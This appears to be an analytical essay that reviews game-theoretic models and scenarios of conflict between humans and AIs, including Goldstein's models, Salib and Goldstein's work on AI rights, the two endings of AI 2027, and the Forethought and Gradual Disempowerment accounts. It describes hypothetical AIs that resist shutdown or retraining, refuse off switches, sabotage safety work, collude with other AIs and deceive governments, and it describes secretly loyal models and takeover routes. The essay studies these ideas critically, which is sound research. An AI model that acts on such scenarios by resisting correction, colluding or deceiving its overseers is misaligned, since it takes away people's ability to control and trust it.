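Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a model that political scientists developed for wars between states. Two players, AIs and humans, dispute a stock of resources. War destroys some of the resources, so both players would prefer some way of sharing them to fighting, as long as they agree about who would win and can trust each other to keep the bargain.

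Suppose two sides dispute 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 from a war, so both would do better with any deal that gives each more than 40. But if each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56, and no division of the 100 units can give both that much.

Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would be especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. They have never fought one, and an AI's test scores don't indicate its odds of winning. Chemical and biological weapons may not work on AIs. Some people may also be so used to thinking of AIs as docile tools that they can't imagine losing to them.

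Even if humans and AIs agree about who would probably win a war, they may fight if the odds are about to change. Suppose they have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war now would destroy 20 units from each year, and the winner would keep the other 160. Humans have an 80% chance of winning now but, because AIs are improving, only a 5% chance next year. Attacking now gives humans 128 units on average (80% of 160). A peace deal would give them at most 124, with all 100 units this year and 24 next year. They couldn't get more next year because the AIs could then expect 76 from a war (95% of 80) and would refuse any less. So the humans attack, although the war destroys 40 units that the two sides could have shared.

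Goldstein points out that some bargains would change each side's chances of winning a conflict. If AIs agreed to let humans install an off switch, they would be weaker in every later negotiation, so they have good reason to refuse even if the rest of the offer is generous.

He also expects such a war to be hard to limit. In his example, each player gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without restraint. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A player therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. In human wars, enemies often settle on limits without discussion, such as a coastline, a ban on gas or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These limits work because each side has something similar to lose. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and many of their data centres may be inside human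 cities, so attacking the machines would kill people.

If both sides included humans and AIs, each would have cities to protect and could respond to an attack on its civilians by attacking the other's. If their AIs were similar, each side could estimate the other's strength by looking at its own. A sudden improvement in one side's AIs could still start a war, but the war would be much like other wars between states.

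Goldstein says his analysis applies equally to one superintelligent AI, a swarm of copies or a union of different AIs, because the structure of the agents matters less than the structure of the game. That is reasonable for these three cases, where one side consists entirely of AIs, but it doesn't apply to sides that include both humans and AIs, because whether an opponent has civilians is part of the game's structure.

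Goldstein explains how AIs could come to act together. They might begin with strikes, then pool money for research, set up a police force to protect one another and finally collect taxes to pay for it. Even without a government, they could rebel inside a country as an ethnic minority might, especially if people had enslaved them. This shows that a united AI side is possible, but not that it is likely. Human leaders might also draw the species boundary themselves. Goldstein suggests that they could blame AIs for lost jobs and start a war as a distraction. Some scholars think Argentina's rulers started the Falklands War in 1982 for that reason.

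His proposed remedies include building AIs to very different designs and giving each a strong national identity, which would make it harder for them to unite against humans. He also proposes giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. This would create a border that both sides could respect, but it would also give AIs elsewhere a state to defect to.

### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use a two-player model to ask whether the law could prevent a war between humans and AI. Under current law, an AI is property. A company that discovers its AI is partly misaligned with it will want to shut the AI down or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent this. Police, courts and perhaps soldiers would help the company, so the AI may see all of humanity as a threat. In this account, humans form one side because they enforce one another's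 property rights.

Each player can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein chose it partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

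A law against deleting AIs would not reliably help. It might let humans exploit an AI as long as they left it 1,500, keeping 3,500 for themselves. The AI would then obey, since rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law could work. Humans would have to leave the AI at least 1,000 to keep it from rebelling, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. AIs would also doubt that humans would honour AI rights that cost humans money.

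Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. A court could enforce a sale like this, but not a treaty between AIs and humanity, because whoever broke the treaty might destroy the court. In their model, each player gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 that an attack would bring.

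They leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But more exchanges aren't always enough. If the players discount each exchange by more than 0.06% relative to the one before, all future exchanges together are worth less than 5,000, however long the players continue. The same is true if trade has more than about a 1 in 1,667 chance of ending after each exchange.

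Mutual attack also remains stable in the new game, because a player who expects an attack still does better by attacking. If peaceful trade would bring each player 6,000 in total, trading is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade would bring 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Contract rights can make peace attractive, but each player still needs some reason to expect the other to choose it.

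Humans must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this depends on which resource the AIs are short of. An AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. But people do need energy to live, so an AI short of energy competes with them for it and has reason to let them starve.

### Adding a third party

Salib and Goldstein suggest that treating all AIs as one player may be accurate, because copies with identical goals might act as one and the first human-level AI might discourage investment in others. But several companies now have comparable models, so one company's success doesn't seem to discourage the others from investing.

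A third party could help keep the peace, even without trade. If other AIs or governments would punish whoever attacked, and the punishment cost the attacker more than 2,000, both players in the table would do better to leave each other alone. A country could also prevent a fight by offering shelter to an AI whose owner wanted to shut it down. The AI gets nothing if it accepts shutdown and 1,000 if it fights back, so it would prefer to flee if the shelter was worth more than 1,000. The owner's government might then quarrel with the country that took the AI in, and that conflict would have humans on both sides.

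But a second AI could also make an attack on humans more attractive. With only two players, an AI that destroys humanity has nobody left to trade with. Suppose instead that it could trade with another AI and gain 2.9 per exchange, compared with 3 from humans. Destroying humanity would then reduce its gain by only 0.1 per exchange, and it would take 50,000 exchanges, rather than 1,667, for peace to be worth more than the attack. The attack becomes less attractive again if the other AI refuses to trade with the attacker, either because it depends on human customers or because it fears being the next victim.

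Two AIs might also attack humans early because they distrust each other. If each expects the other to seize humanity's resources, an AI that leaves humans alone no longer gets the 3,000 shown in the table and may get nothing.

### Two endings of one story

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, has several AIs and two rival states. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is a few months ahead of its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. Researchers at OpenBrain find signs that the company's best model, Agent-4, is sabotaging their safety work. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to stop using it, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

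In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, has somewhat different aims from Agent-5, but the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each then tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments put AIs in charge of factories and armies. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, although the governments believe it will serve both countries. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone to make room for its factories.

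Until the treaty, the conflict looks like an arms race between two sides, each with humans and an AI. The AIs benefit because each government sees the other as the enemy. They cooperate because neither AI wants to fight the other and they can build a successor that both trust. An appendix on how superintelligent AIs could coordinate presents the argument for this.

The agreement would be more doubtful if DeepCent-2 feared its partner. Agent-5 is far more capable than DeepCent-2 when they make the agreement, and by Christia's reasoning the weaker partner should worry about what happens after they win. DeepCent-2 could report Agent-5 to the Chinese government, which could warn Washington. But American leaders have already refused a Chinese offer to pause because they think they are winning, and they would probably see the warning as another attempt to slow them down.

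In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reconsider. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate. When researchers question isolated copies, the copies contradict one another because they can't coordinate their answers. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and eventually builds AIs that are loyal to the committee. So whether the copies act as one agent depends partly on whether OpenBrain lets them communicate.

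DeepCent-2 is misaligned with its owners in this ending too, but here it makes a secret deal with the American government and its AI. In return for resources in deep space, it tricks China into accepting an unfavourable treaty. One side consists of American leaders, an AI loyal to them, and DeepCent-2, which is loyal to nobody. The other side consists of Chinese leaders, who think DeepCent-2 works for them.

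DeepCent-2 betrays the Chinese government in both endings of "AI 2027", once to an AI and once to a human government with its own AI. The scenario evidently doesn't assume that an AI would always prefer other AIs. DeepCent-2 deals with whoever can offer it the most and be trusted to deliver. This is close to Davidson's argument that humans could outbid a conspiracy of AIs, though it offers little comfort to the people of the losing country.

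*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, has more close rivals than the organisation's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Three American companies are close together, and none has the lead that OpenBrain had in *AI 2027*. A commenter on the newer scenario describes the resulting treaty as limiting one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, with the rest going to people through markets and companies. An AI with a robot police force enforces the treaty, so humans would keep their share only as long as that AI respected it.

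### Factions that humans might join

Scott Alexander considered a more gradual version in *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* (2023), which draws on conversations with Kokotajlo and others. The CCF, or compute-centric framework, is Tom Davidson's forecast of fast but continuous progress, in which no single AI gets far enough ahead to seize power alone. In Alexander's version, AIs, some of them misaligned with humans, slowly take over the economy and form factions.

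Alexander compares humans in this world to Native Americans in the United States today, who could not win a war against everyone else but still have land and rights. He suggests three reasons they keep these: some people object to mistreating Native Americans, they could do more damage than their remaining land is worth, and other minorities would fear being next. Humans would lose the second protection as AIs grew stronger. The third resembles Hanson's point about precedents, but AIs might easily agree that humans are a special case. Kokotajlo put the chance of AIs with varied aims keeping a legal order that protects humans at about 5%.

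Which AI factions form depends on how companies adapt their models. If a company trains one model and only gives its copies different instructions, all the copies may have similar values. The world might then have three to ten factions, one for each large developer. These factions could make treaties, as states do, but would need no courts or elections to settle disagreements among their own members, so humans would have no institutions to share with them. If companies trained the AI that runs factories separately from the one that directs traffic, factions might be smaller and more varied, and could find human support useful. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* reports that Kokotajlo wasn't very enthusiastic about promoting this variety, because it would help only if a long chain of assumptions held.

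Alexander also explains why humans might keep adding AIs to their own side after noticing the danger. A Native American leader who was losing a war might invite the British to help, forcing the rival leader to invite the French. The United States and China could similarly keep giving AIs more power to avoid falling behind each other. In this scenario, both sides include humans and AIs, and humans as a whole lose, much as the indigenous peoples of Mexico did as a result of the war against the Aztec empire.

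### A few people with obedient AIs

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a conflict in which AIs do exactly what someone wants, and a small group uses them to seize power from everyone else. In the past, people who tried this needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AIs do these jobs, a leader may no longer need anyone's consent.

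To prepare a coup, the head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to that person. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until armies were using secretly loyal AIs. Forethought points out that researchers have already built models that hide their true goals. The secretly loyal AIs would appear to serve the army or the public until the coup, so anyone who tried to identify the sides beforehand would get them wrong.

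A related story, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, describes a CEO who takes control with the help of AIs that obey the company. Neither ending of *AI 2027* includes this outcome. In the race ending no human controls the AIs, and in the slowdown ending the head of the company shares control with officials and others. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the CEO story requires AIs that obey their developer, which many safety researchers doubt, and one company with a commanding lead. If rivals were close behind, a single group would find it harder to act against the government and the public.

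In scenarios where a few people use AIs to stage a coup, training keeps the AIs loyal to the plotters. If that training fails, the AIs might report the plot, or they might help the plotters seize power and then take it from them. In the second case, the conflict would begin with the plotters and their AIs against everyone else and end with AIs ruling all humans, including the plotters.

Someone who expects a revolt by all AIs may want to concentrate AI in a few well-guarded projects, where people can test it more carefully. This would also increase the risk of a coup, because whoever ran those projects would have fewer rivals. Training AIs to refuse illegal orders would reduce that risk, but only if the training works and nobody can secretly undo it.

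### A loss without an opponent

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control even if no AI or human plotted to take it. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AIs take over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

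A government that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies can ignore a strike without losing much revenue. Companies that no longer employ many people may lobby for laws that suit machines, which may make it even harder for people to find work. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because each company replaces its staff when its competitors do, and each government allows it to avoid falling behind other countries.

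In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, there is no enemy AI for humans to unite against or win over with a better offer. The scenario depends on divisions among humans, because if all governments acted together, they could tax AI labour or reserve some decisions for people without fear of losing to a rival. It is therefore more a result of competition between human groups than a conflict between humans and AIs.

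People who live on income from shares in AI companies might also defend the new arrangement. If others tried to reverse it, the conflict could then be between owners and everyone else, as could happen in the world Hanson forecasts.

### Which authors argue for their sides

| Account | Sides | What holds the AIs together | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | AIs and some human helpers against other humans | An unexplained shared aim | Openly assumed |
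| Cotra | Copies of one model against humans | Shared training | Motive argued, unity mostly assumed |
| Goldstein | AIs against humans | A government or a shared grievance | Argued to be possible |
| Salib and Goldstein | AIs against humans | Identical goals, or a lack of rival AIs | Mostly assumed, with a brief defence |
| *AI 2027*, race | Two AIs against humans, who think they face each other | A deal and a shared successor | Argued |
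| *AI 2027*, slowdown | US leaders and two AIs against Chinese leaders | Training for one AI, payment for the other | Argued through the story |
| *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* | Shifting factions, some perhaps with humans | Shared values within each model | Argued, but depends on training |
| Forethought | A few humans and their AIs against most humans | Loyalty to the plotters | Argued |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None | Nothing needed | Argued |

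Karnofsky could reasonably assume that AIs would unite, because he wanted to know whether united AIs could win. But he didn't show that they would unite, so his answer isn't evidence that a war between humans and AIs is likely. A detailed story doesn't prove that its sides are realistic either. *AI 2027* explains why Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would make a deal, but it also assumes how capable each AI is and what it wants.

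A government can't prepare for all of these cases in the same way. Paying AIs to inform on one another could help against a conspiracy, but not against institutions that stop needing people. Slowing AI development would give people more time in most of these cases. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, published that July, for the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Progress that might otherwise take a year would take perhaps a decade, with several companies in several countries developing AI slowly. That would also make a coup by any one of them harder, but two governments that see each other as the main enemy would have to agree to it first.
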